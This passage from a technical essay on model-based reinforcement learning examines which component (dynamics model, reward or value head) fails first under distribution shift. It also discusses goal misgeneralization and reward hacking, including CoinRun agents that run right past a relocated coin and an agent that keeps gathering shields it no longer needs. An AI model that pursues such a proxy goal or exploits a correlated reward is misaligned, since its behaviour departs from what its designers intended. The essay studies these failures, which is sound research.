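The part that failed first is usually the one that failed at the weaker shift, measured for example by the percentage by which gravity departs from its training value. An experiment with one test condition can show that the reward head had failed and the dynamics model had not, but it cannot show how strong a shift it takes for either to begin failing. Lee and colleagues tested at two distances from the training range, "moderate" and "extreme", which is the minimum needed to establish an order.

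The order can also depend on the threshold. Suppose an experimenter increases a shift in three stages and finds these ratios of shifted error to in-distribution error:

| | Weak shift | Medium shift | Strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | 1.6 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Reward head | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

If a part counts as failed once its error reaches 1.5 times its original value, the dynamics model fails first, at the weak shift. With a threshold of 2, the reward head fails first, at the medium shift. Both thresholds are defensible, so an experimenter who picks one after seeing the data can get either result. Experimenters can avoid this by publishing the full error curves, or by setting the threshold in advance based on its effect on performance, for example at the error that lowers the return by a tenth.

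### The simulation lemma as a common currency

Reinforcement learning theory offers a way to convert both errors into value. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the error in a policy's value when the agent computes it with a slightly wrong model. Let $e_R$ be the largest error in predicted reward for any state and action. Let $e_P$ be the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, which is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then for every state and any fixed policy

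$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \le \frac{e_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, e_P\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V$ is the true value and $\hat V$ the value in the learned model. The proof takes a few lines. A value is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so the difference between the two values is

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \big[r - \hat r\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[p(s') - \hat p(s')\big]V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s')\big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big]$$

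with rewards and transitions averaged over the policy's actions in $s$.

- The reward difference is at most $e_R$.
- In the middle sum, $V$ lies between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a share $e_P$ of the probability from the best state to the worst changes the expected value by at most $e_P R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.
- The last sum is an average of value errors, so it cannot exceed the largest value error in any state, $\Delta$.

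Together these give

$$\Delta \le e_R + \frac{\gamma\, e_P R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta$$

and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma. Some papers, such as *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), measure transition error as the sum of absolute differences in probability. That sum is twice the total variation distance, so their formula has an extra factor of one half.

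With $\gamma = 0.9$, $R_{\max} = 1$, $e_R = 0.05$ and $e_P = 0.01$, the reward term in the bound is $0.05/0.1 = 0.5$ and the dynamics term is $0.9 \times 0.01/0.01 = 0.9$. The dynamics error is one fifth the size of the reward error but adds more to the bound, because a reward error affects one step's reward, while a wrong transition puts the agent in a state whose whole future may be worth up to 10 points less.

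The conversion depends on the discount factor. With these errors, the two terms are equal at $\gamma \approx 0.83$, and the reward term is larger below that. The same two measurements can therefore rank the parts either way, depending on how far ahead the agent looks.

### What the bound leaves out

The lemma gives an upper bound on the damage, and the actual damage may be far lower. If the learned model is value equivalent for the policy in question, its transition errors do no damage, however large $e_P$ is. In the example above, the actual damage could be 0.5 from the reward error and 0.1 from the dynamics error, which reverses the order of the bounds. The lemma is a good reason not to compare 0.05 with 0.01 directly, but it doesn't show which part did more damage.

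For far-sighted agents the bound also stops being informative. At DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, no value can exceed 333 if rewards are at most 1, yet an $e_P$ of 0.01 gives a dynamics term of about 1,108. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess to the proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions instead, and for $R_{\max} = 1$ they obtain

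$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-e_R}{1-\gamma(1-e_P)}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the dynamics error alone now causes a loss of at most 0.83, and the reward error alone still causes a loss of at most 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.997$, these bounds are about 256 and 17.

No tighter bound is possible from $e_R$ and $e_P$ alone. Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it, in which one state gives a reward of 1 forever and another gives 0 forever. The learned model predicts a reward of $1-e_R$ in the good state and wrongly assigns probability $e_P$ to moving to the bad state at every step. A sharper comparison needs information about the particular environment.

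Both versions use the largest error over all states, which nobody can measure in a large environment. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that averages the transition error over the states the policy visits in the learned model, but its dynamics term is twice as large. An experimenter with a simulator can estimate that average.

Total variation suits small, discrete worlds better than continuous ones. If a model predicts with certainty that a robot arm will stop at 2.001 metres, when it will stop at exactly 2.000, the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. A distance between states would be a better measure there, but it brings back the problem of units.

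### Errors that compound

Researchers often report a dynamics model's one-step error, but an agent that imagines a long future feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so errors can compound. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, gives the usual estimate. If the one-step error is at most $\epsilon$ and the environment can stretch the distance between two states by a factor $L$ at each step, the error after $H$ steps can grow roughly like $\epsilon L^H/(L-1)$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1.1$, it could reach about 0.67 after 20 steps.

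How much the prediction error grows depends on the system. Lambert, Pister and Calandra trained networks on simple simulated systems in which they could set how quickly a disturbance dies out. When disturbances died out, the error soon levelled off. As the systems approached instability, predictions got worse quickly, and in unstable systems the errors grew too fast to plot. The system's dynamics mattered more than the choice of model or training method.

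In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the baseline's error grew between one step and 20 steps ahead by a factor of about 1.2 in a navigation task (from 0.317 to 0.382), 2.8 in the block task (from 0.372 to 1.034) and 6.5 in the arm task (from 0.046 to 0.299 radians). The one-step error alone would make the arm model look much safer for long planning than it is.

A dynamics model that passes the threshold at one step may fail it over the 16 steps that DreamerV3 imagines, so the experimenter should test it over the horizon the agent uses. The reward head reads the states that the dynamics model predicts, so a wrong reward at step 15 of an imagined future may come from a wrong state. Testing the reward head on states that the encoder computes from real observations measures its own error, and any extra error on imagined states comes from the dynamics model. Separating these two sources of error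 is more complicated for the value head, but successor features make it possible.

### Classifying shifts by what changes

A shift can make one part fail by construction, in which case the failure doesn't show how well that part generalizes. The survey of zero-shot generalisation sorts test environments by whether the agent's states, the dynamics, the observations or the reward function vary. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly separates "task generalisation", where only the reward function changes, from "dynamics generalisation", where only the transitions change. A model-based agent can also meet a shift in an unchanged environment, because a new policy takes it to different states.

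| Shift | Example | What stays the same | Part under strain by construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | new colours or camera angle | transitions and rewards | encoder, and through it every other part |
| Layout | the coin is in a new place | the rules for transitions and rewards | value head, since the same spot now has a different value |
| Physics | a heavier pole | the reward rule | dynamics model, and the value head with it |
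| Rewarded objects | gems pay instead of coins | transitions | reward head, and the value head with it |
| Visiting policy | the agent explores a new area | transitions and rewards | value head, if it estimates the old policy's value |

When the rewarded objects change, a frozen reward head must be wrong, because nothing it has seen indicates that gems are now rewarded. According to the survey, designers often have to give the policy some indication of the current goal when rewards vary. If the reward head fails first without such an indication, its failure shows only that it lacked information about the new goal.

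A change of physics has the opposite bias, toward the dynamics model failing first. *A Relational Intervention Approach for Unsupervised Dynamics Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Gong and Tao, 2022) defines this setting as one where states and actions are the same but the transitions between them differ. A frozen dynamics model that sees only the current state and action cannot predict correctly under both the old and the new rule. It can do better if it also reads recent transitions, from which it might infer, for example, that a pole has become heavier. Lee and colleagues build such a model, and report that even a minimal change in the pole's mass makes an ordinary dynamics model inaccurate. It would therefore be surprising if a dynamics model stayed accurate longer than the reward head after a change of physics.

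Shifts in layout or appearance allow a fairer comparison between the dynamics model and the reward and value heads, because they leave the true transition and reward rules unchanged. A layout shift can still separate features that always occurred together in training, such as the coin and the right-hand end of the level. An appearance shift damages the input to both parts, so the encoder may have caused a failure that follows a change of colours. Giving the heads the state that the encoder computes for the same scene in its original colours would show whether they work when their input is correct.

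A change of policy is the easiest of these shifts to overlook. MuZero's poor predictions for unfamiliar policies, measured by He, are one example of this shift. *Live in the Moment* (2022) describes a dynamics model that adapts to the current policy, and tests it every 1,000 steps on 1,000 new samples from that policy. On a simulated hopping robot, the adapted model's multi-step error was much smaller than that of a model trained without the adaptation. If an experimenter evaluates the dynamics model on stored data from earlier policies and the reward head on the new policy's data, only the reward head is tested under the shift.

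Most existing environments do not isolate these cases. Of the 55 that the survey catalogues, 34 combine several kinds of variation. Ten vary only the observations, nine only the states, one only the dynamics, and none only the reward function. In many environments a random seed sets several features of a level at once, so an experimenter who trains on one set of seeds and tests on others cannot tell which kind of shift caused a failure.

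### What a report has to state

Before anyone can read an order of failure from a published result, the report has to give the following:

- **The shift.** What changed, what the experimenter held constant, and at how many strengths the tests ran.
- **The unit.** How the report measures each part's error, with the same measure under training conditions and for a trivial predictor. If the unit is return, it should give all four combinations of true and learned parts.
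- **The threshold.** The level that counts as failure and the reason for it, chosen before the results came in, or else the complete error curves.
- **The horizon.** How many steps ahead the dynamics model predicted, how many steps the agent uses, and the discount factor.
- **The states.** Which policy collected the test data, and whether the reward and value heads read states from real observations or imagined ones.
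- **The spread.** How many agents the experimenter trained from scratch, and in how many of them the same part failed first. An average over five agents can show the reward head failing first when the dynamics model did so in two of them.

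## Whether a reward head is a goal or a prediction

An experiment that meets all of these requirements can show convincingly that the reward head failed before the dynamics model. But the thesis is about goals, so this result is relevant only if the reward head represents the agent's goal. The head is built to predict reward, and whether its predictions also serve as the agent's goal depends on how the rest of the agent uses them.

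### What the head learns

Engineers fit a reward head by supervised learning, the method that also teaches networks to label photographs. The training examples are situations the agent has met, each paired with the reward that the environment paid there, and training adjusts the head until its outputs match the payments. With a squared-error loss and unlimited data, the best possible head gives the average payment for each state and action:

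$$\hat r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r \mid s,a\right]$$

The reward head's loss depends only on accuracy. Correctly predicting 0 for an empty corridor is as good as correctly predicting 10 for a coin, and nothing in the training pushes the head towards high-reward situations.

Suppose the coins in training always lay beside a wall, and the reward head outputs a reward of 10 for a wall with no coin near it. That output is a false prediction about the environment, just like a dynamics model's prediction that the character will clear a gap when it will fall in. If an engineer trained an identical network on the same images to predict whether an enemy will appear, few people would describe its mistakes as mistaken goals.

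Beliefs and goals differ in what should change when they don't match the world. Someone who believes a shop is open and finds it closed should give up the belief, while someone who wants it to be open may try to get it opened. A reward head belongs with beliefs, because training changes its output to fit the rewards and never changes the rewards to fit its output.

In an imagined future, part of the head's error comes from the dynamics model's predicted states, and *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) bounds the two parts separately. Let $z_t$ be the true internal state at step $t$, $\hat z_t$ the imagined one, $\epsilon_R$ the head's largest error on true states, and $L$ a limit on how fast its output changes as the state changes. Then

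$$|\hat r(\hat z_t) - r(z_t)| \le L\,\lVert \hat z_t - z_t\rVert + \epsilon_R$$

Over an imagined future of $H$ steps, the reward head's own error adds at most $H\epsilon_R$ to the error in total reward, but the error inherited from the dynamics model can grow with $H^2$ because state error accumulates. For example, if $\epsilon_R = 0.05$, $L = 1$ and the state error grows by 0.01 per step, then over 5 steps the head's own error contributes up to 0.25 and the inherited error up to 0.15. Over 20 steps, the limits are 1.0 and 2.1. An agent that looks far ahead can therefore badly misjudge a plan's reward mainly because its dynamics model is wrong.

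Even a perfect reward head may encode more than its designer's goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that people's beliefs about how to reach their goals often distort the reward functions they write. A designer who wants treasure chests opened might also reward the agent for picking up keys, because keys open chests. A head that correctly predicts the reward for keys has learned the designer's belief about how to reach the goal as well as the goal itself.

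### Where a prediction does the work of a goal

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes decision-time planning, in which an agent reasons about the action it is about to take, from background planning, which doesn't immediately improve the next decision. Dreamer's training in imagination is background planning. An error in the reward head can change a frozen agent's behaviour only if the agent uses that head at decision time.

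| Design | Use of predicted reward in the deployed agent | Effect of a wrong reward head on the frozen agent |
|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | scores every candidate plan | the agent heads for whatever the head overrates |
| MuZero | enters the tree search together with value and policy estimates | the action may change, depending on the other estimates |
| Dreamer | none | none, although earlier errors may have shaped the policy |
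| Planner supplied with the true reward function | no learned reward exists | not applicable |
| Model-free actor-critic | no reward head exists | not applicable |

Zhao describes what happens when an agent imagines states it could never reach. Decision-time planning produces plans for impossible outcomes, and background planning produces false value estimates that can destabilize learning. Reward errors should also affect both plans and value estimates.

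*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) contains a small example of the training route. A world model generated the responses of a text game while a policy chose commands. When the policy tried "dance", the generated response said that dancing was impossible but also that the score had gone up by ten points. The policy then tried "sing", which the game doesn't support either. The real game had given no points, but the invented points changed what the policy did next, and so changed what it could learn from in the rest of the imagined episode.

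Supplying the true reward function, as Lee and colleagues did, rules out a wrong reward head, but the agent can still seem to pursue the wrong goal. In *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), a planner had to go to whichever goal was active, and the experimenters added noise to the model's estimate of the variable that marks the active goal. The agent ended in a hazard in 35 of 240 episodes, ran out of time in 8, and succeeded in the other 197. In three of the four failures illustrated in the paper, the agent had committed to the inactive goal and walked into the hazard. The experimenters had corrupted only the agent's estimate of the state, though someone watching these episodes might conclude that it had the wrong goal.

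### The intervention test

In simple cases, knowing an agent's design is enough to tell whether its reward head is a goal or a prediction. For an agent such as MuZero, in which several estimates influence each action, an experimenter can find out by editing the reward head's output and watching what the agent does.

1. Freeze the trained agent and pick an outcome that it does not currently seek, such as standing on a blue tile.
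2. Record how often it reaches a blue tile in a few hundred episodes.
3. Add a fixed amount to the reward head's output whenever the state contains the character on a blue tile, and leave every other part alone.
4. Run the same episodes again, and compare.

Suppose a planner chooses between going to a coin, with a predicted reward of 10, and going to a blue tile, with a predicted reward of 0. If the experimenter adds 12 to the reward head's output for the tile, a planner like PlaNet will go to the tile, so its reward head acts as its goal. If an agent's behaviour does not change, its reward head is not directing it, at least not with an edit of that size.

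A null result can also have more ordinary causes. The tile may lie beyond the planning horizon, or the added reward may be too small to outweigh the value head's estimates, so the experimenter should try several reward sizes and distances to the tile. Any disturbance to the head might change the planner's actions, so the experimenter should also edit it with random noise of the same size as a control. Movement towards the edited outcome in particular is the useful evidence.

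Dreamer's design makes this test come out negative. To find out whether the head shapes the policy's goal during training, an experimenter can instead retrain the policy in imagination with the edited head and check whether the new policy seeks blue tiles. If it does, the head can instil a goal, but the original policy could still be pursuing something else that earned the same predicted rewards in training.

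Researchers have run similar tests on agents that have no reward head. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that pushes boxes onto targets, and located activations that encode its planned route square by square. In some levels the agent could take a short or a long path, and it took the short one by default. When the researchers changed the activations at the start of the level to mark the long path, the agent's plan and later moves changed to match. A plan is more specific than a goal, but the result shows that a network without a separate planning module can contain a representation that guides its behaviour.

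*Represented but Not Used* (2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models, where a researcher can read an estimate of a situation's value from the activations even though the policy may not use it. The paper compares two kinds of edit to the activations. One changes them along the direction from which a probe, a small network trained to read the activations, can best recover the value. The other uses the changes in activation that naturally accompany a change in value. Being able to read a quantity from a network doesn't show that editing the activations along the same direction will change the agent's behaviour. The paper measures the effect of each edit by the flip rate, which is the share of decisions in which the chosen action changes, and by task success. Both measures are needed because an edit that merely confuses the agent will also flip many actions.

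### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues first showed that a value head and a policy can fail in different ways. They used CoinRun, a game from Procgen, a benchmark with randomly generated levels. The character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10 points, and ends the episode. The researchers trained the agents from screen images with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common model-free method in which a critic estimates value during training and an actor chooses the actions.

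In every training level, the coin lay at the right end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers placed it at a random accessible spot. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They did so a little less often than a policy that could not see the coin, so the coin had a small influence.

The researchers then varied how often they placed the coin at random during training. When they did so in only 2 per cent of levels, the agents went for the coin much more often in the test, and higher percentages improved this further. A few levels in which "go to the coin" and "go right" earned different rewards were enough to change which of the two the agents learned. It is therefore hard to blame the failure on a general weakness in learned goals, since an agent can hardly learn a distinction that is absent from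 its training data.

A related experiment in mazes was less encouraging. The reward was a piece of cheese, at first always in the upper right corner. The researchers then placed it at random within a region around that corner and enlarged the region step by step. The agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, although the corner was by then an unreliable place to look. Breaking a correlation does not always remove the shortcut quickly, and the amount of variation needed depends on the task.

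#### What the critic valued

The researchers tested whether the critic had learned to value the coin by recording its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Maps of which parts of the image affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

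So far, the critic and the actor seem to make the same mistake. To tell them apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. If the actor were pursuing what the critic valued, it should have stopped at the wall or returned after passing through it. Instead, all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through.

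This experiment therefore has three different objectives. The reward function gave reward for the coin, the critic assigned the highest value to the wall, and the actor moved right. An experimenter who inferred the agent's goal from the value head would have predicted that it would stop at the wall, and would have been wrong all 114 times. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's objective a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", since the actor learned from a critic that had learned a stand-in for the coin.

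This is less surprising given what the critic does in PPO. It helps decide which actions to reinforce during training, and the actor doesn't use it after deployment. The critic only has to be accurate in the states the agent visits in training, and none of those were beyond the wall. Its estimates could be good in those states, and the actor could learn from these estimates to move right, without either the critic or the actor representing the coin.

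Because these agents had no dynamics model, the experiment cannot show an objective failing before a dynamics model does. But it does show that we can't treat a value head's output as the policy's goal without separately checking behaviour.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suggests another reading of such failures. The training levels can be treated as a model of the conditions the agent will later face, and the agent exploits an error in that model, much as a planner exploits an error in a learned model. On this reading, the CoinRun agents did well according to a model in which coins are always at the end of the level. Their mistake is then about where coins are, which makes it an error of knowledge as much as of goals.

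### Later experiments on learned goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines whether a different training objective can prevent the failure. Standard training maximizes average reward over the training levels, while the alternative minimizes the largest expected regret. Regret is the gap between the policy's reward in a level and the reward the best policy would get there.

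Suppose the coin is in a different place in one CoinRun level out of a thousand, and a policy that always runs right misses it. The policy loses 10 points in that level but only 0.01 points per level on average, so training on average reward does little to correct it. Its largest regret, however, is the full 10 points. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest regret. In grid-world experiments, standard training on randomized levels produced misgeneralizing agents. Methods that select levels by regret were more robust, although they did not always find the policy that minimizes the largest regret. These methods still need levels that separate the intended goal from the substitute, because otherwise policies pursuing either goal have the same regret everywhere.

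*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies what agents pursue after training on one goal or on two in sequence. Brown and Young used PPO to train 108 agents to find an object of a given shape and colour in a maze. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then a different one, for 3 million steps per stage. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 object pairs, including shapes and a colour that no agent had seen in training, with 100 episodes per pair.

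Nothing in training determined what the agents should do with two objects, so their choices might have been erratic. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score for each agent and modelling the probability of choosing A over B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of the rest. The agents therefore behaved roughly as if they ranked objects on a single scale.

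The agents' choices also depended on their whole training history. Preferences for features of the first goal persisted through the second stage of training, even when the second goal lacked those features. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and valued the second goal's new feature less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the two stages could change the final preferences considerably.

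A reward head may therefore not show everything a policy pursues. A new reward head fitted only to second-stage data could predict those rewards perfectly and still omit the first-stage features that the policy continues to pursue. These agents had no such head, but the same gap could arise in any agent whose policy has a longer training history than its reward head. Dreamer 4 is one such agent, because its policy starts as an imitation of human players.

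The experiments also show that it is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than colour did. In one maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour, 89 per cent of the time (n = 102). The two studies used different objects and training, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that no simple rule covers both. Brown and Young had more success with a model that simulates how a few hidden preference variables change over a training sequence. It predicts the choices of agents trained on types of sequence that were not used to fit it.

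### Turner's argument and the reply from planning

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes the best-known case against equating reward with an agent's goal. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. He argues that reinforcement learning does not in general produce such agents. Instead, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". When an agent puts rubbish in a bin and receives a reward, the update strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognizing rubbish and moving towards it, whether or not the agent ever represented the reward.

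Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, as the colour blue accompanied the correct shelf in the warehouse example. He also points out that people usually refuse to change themselves to care only about pleasure, because that would conflict with what they care about now.

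The CoinRun agents fit this account. They had learned to move right, which had always preceded the reward, and kept moving right when the reward no longer followed. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO. He had considered a few model-based designs and thought the main lessons applied to them too, though he expected the design to affect which values an agent develops.

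In comments on Turner's essay, several researchers disputed its argument. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world would usually earn more reward by choosing actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. He expected training to favour such policies over time. Steven Byrnes preferred the weaker claim that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. He thought an agent's first rewarded experiences might lead it to want the completed task, the reward or both, depending on the algorithm and on what the agent later explores.

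A later online discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, gives an example in which one training algorithm produces both kinds of agent. A network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. A simple network with no input learns to choose left, and it keeps choosing left if the rewarded lever changes after training. A network with memory that receives its reward history, trained while the rewarded lever changes, learns to try the other lever after a few failures, and it still does this when its weights are frozen. The algorithm is model-free in both cases, yet the second network responds to reward when it acts. The discussion concludes that whether an agent optimizes reward depends on the environment, the network and the amount of training as well as on the algorithm.

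Turner's argument assumes that reward plays no part when the agent chooses its actions, but PlaNet's planner ranks plans by predicted reward. If the reward head predicts too much reward at the end wall, the planner sends the agent there, so in practice the agent has the wrong goal.

An agent that heads for a wall because its reward head wrongly predicts reward there can be described as wanting the wall, or as wanting reward and having a false belief about where it is. Both descriptions imply the same behaviour while the agent is frozen, but they imply different behaviour once it learns again. Suppose the agent reaches the wall, receives no reward, and the engineers train its reward head on that experience. The predicted reward for the wall falls, and the agent stops going there without any other change. One would expect this if the agent wanted reward and was mistaken about where to find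 it. An agent with a lasting desire for walls would keep going to them after learning that they give no reward.

PlaNet is therefore mixed evidence for the thesis. Its reward head directs its behaviour, as step 2 of the inference requires. But the head does this by being a belief about reward, so its failure shows that beliefs about reward generalized less far than beliefs about dynamics. In Dreamer, the policy may hold something more like a lasting goal, but the reward head's test error doesn't measure it.

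### Which failures count as goal misgeneralization

Since the components don't settle what an agent's goal is, some researchers define goals by behaviour alone. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) builds its definition from two simpler ones. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if engineers can tune it to do the task well there in little time compared with training a model from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* of doing the task if, without further tuning, we can view the behaviour as doing the task well. The model need not contain a representation of the goal.

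Goal misgeneralization then occurs when three conditions hold in the test setting:

- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the partner competently and was penalized repeatedly. It could observe its past rewards throughout, so it had evidence that the route was wrong.

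Langosco and colleagues tested their own definition, which combines low reward with goal-directed behaviour, in a grid world small enough to make the calculation feasible. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that a policy that walked to the goal's old position was an agent, and a 0.0674 probability for one that had memorized a route and got lost. But the definition doesn't require that the policy could have achieved the intended goal. A robot that gathers keys because it never learned to open chests would meet the definition if it gathered them efficiently, but Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of capability.

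Neither definition mentions a reward head, and applying Shah and colleagues' definition to component failures gives results that one would not predict from the component errors alone. The cases below are hypothetical, except the fourth, which follows one of their experiments.

| Agent under the shift | Reward head | Goal misgeneralization? |
|---|---|---|
| A planner goes efficiently to a bare wall, and a few new examples for its reward head correct this | wrong | yes |
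| A planner's reward head gives erratic scores, and the agent wanders | wrong | no, since no other goal fits the behaviour |
| A Dreamer-type policy collects the coin | wrong | no, since the behaviour is as intended |
| A policy gathers shields it no longer needs | could be accurate | yes |
| A planner with the true reward function falls into gaps that its dynamics model misjudges | none | no, since the capability failed |

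The fourth case comes from a game in which each apple earns 1 point, each collision with a monster loses 1 point, and shields protect the character but earn nothing. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After the agent had destroyed the monsters, it kept gathering shields and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on the long episodes. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced situations without monsters and did not make this mistake.

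The short episodes contained the correct reward information, because the agent ate some apples and never earned a point for a shield. A reward head trained on the same data could therefore have predicted the reward for both objects correctly. But the policy had learned that shields are worth picking up, which was useful while monsters were around. The reward head in such an agent could pass every accuracy test while the agent pursued the wrong thing.

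Component errors and goal misgeneralization can therefore each occur without the other. To connect them, an experimenter needs to show that the failed head directs the behaviour, that the behaviour is competent, and that the agent could still do the intended task. The last condition depends on what "quickly tuned" means in Shah and colleagues' definition of capability, which they call provisional. One practical measure would be the number of rewarded episodes needed to repair the agent, compared with the number needed to train a new one. If repair takes nearly as many episodes, the agent has lost capabilities as well as its goal.

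## Separating knowledge from objective in value errors

The CoinRun critic's high estimates beside the end wall could mean that it is wrong about what earns reward, or that it correctly values coins but falsely predicts a coin beside every wall. Step 3 of the inference treats every value-head error as an error about the goal, so it requires a way to tell these two cases apart.

### Successor features

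A value combines where the policy will take the agent with what is rewarded there. If every state gives a fixed reward, the value of state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,s')\,R(s')$$

where $R(s')$ is the reward in state $s'$, and $M^\pi(s,s')$ is the discounted number of visits to $s'$ that the agent can expect after starting in $s$. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced this table of expected visits, the successor representation. Dayan showed that an agent can learn it by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction to agree better with the prediction made one step later.

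A table with an entry for every pair of states is impractical for a game that the agent sees as images. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with features, which are numbers that describe a transition, such as a 1 if the character touches a coin and a 0 if it doesn't. Let $\phi$ be the list of features for a transition and $w$ a list of weights, one per feature, and suppose that the reward is the weighted sum $r = \phi\cdot w$. The weights are the same at every step, so they can be taken out of the sum over time:

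$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_1\cdot w + \gamma\,\phi_2\cdot w + \gamma^2\phi_3\cdot w + \dots\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_1 + \gamma\phi_2 + \gamma^2\phi_3 + \dots\right]\cdot w = \psi^\pi(s)\cdot w$$

The list $\psi^\pi(s)$ contains the successor features of state $s$. Each entry is the expected discounted total of one feature under the policy $\pi$. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that if the features just mark which state the agent is in, $\psi^\pi(s)$ is a row of Dayan's table.

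Barreto and colleagues give the example of a producer whose production line is stable but whose prices change. New prices change $w$ and leave $\psi$ alone. They suggest that an agent with this structure would only have to relearn the part that changed. It can learn $w$ by ordinary regression, fitting observed rewards to features. It can learn $\psi$ with any method that learns values, because $\psi$ obeys the same kind of equation, with features in place of rewards:

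$$\psi^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_1 + \gamma\,\psi^\pi(s_1)\right]$$

Here $s_1$ is the next state.

### Splitting a value error into parts

Let primes mark learned quantities, so that the agent estimates $\psi'\cdot w'$ where the true value is $\psi\cdot w$. Writing $\psi'$ as $\psi + (\psi'-\psi)$ and $w'$ as $w + (w'-w)$, and multiplying out, gives

$$\psi'\cdot w' - \psi\cdot w = \underbrace{(\psi'-\psi)\cdot w}_{\text{knowledge}} + \underbrace{\psi\cdot(w'-w)}_{\text{objective}} + \underbrace{(\psi'-\psi)\cdot(w'-w)}_{\text{shared}}$$

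The knowledge part is the error that would remain if the agent had the true reward weights. The objective part is the error that would remain if the agent predicted its future correctly. The shared part appears only when both the reward weights and the predictions are wrong.

Suppose an agent in a simplified CoinRun predicts reward as a weighted sum of two features, "touched the coin" and "touched the end wall" (the numbers here are invented). In training, both features become 1 on the same step, and the agent receives 10 points, so the rewards determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 6) all fit perfectly. The weights the agent learns depend on their starting values. Because the features are always equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so weights that begin at 0 and 2 end at 4 and 6. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating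 Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which studies agents that exploit a reward only correlated with the intended one, also assumes a linear reward and links it to successor features.

At test time the coin is elsewhere. The policy runs right and touches the wall on its third action, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the true successor features are (0, 0.81). The true weights are (10, 0), so the true value of running right is 0. Suppose the learned successor features are (0.1, 0.8) and the learned weights are (4, 6). The learned value is then 0.1 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.2, and the error splits as follows.

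| Part | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.1 × 10 − 0.01 × 0 | 1.00 |
| Objective | 0 × (−6) + 0.81 × 6 | 4.86 |
| Shared | 0.1 × (−6) − 0.01 × 6 | −0.66 |
| Total error | | 5.20 |

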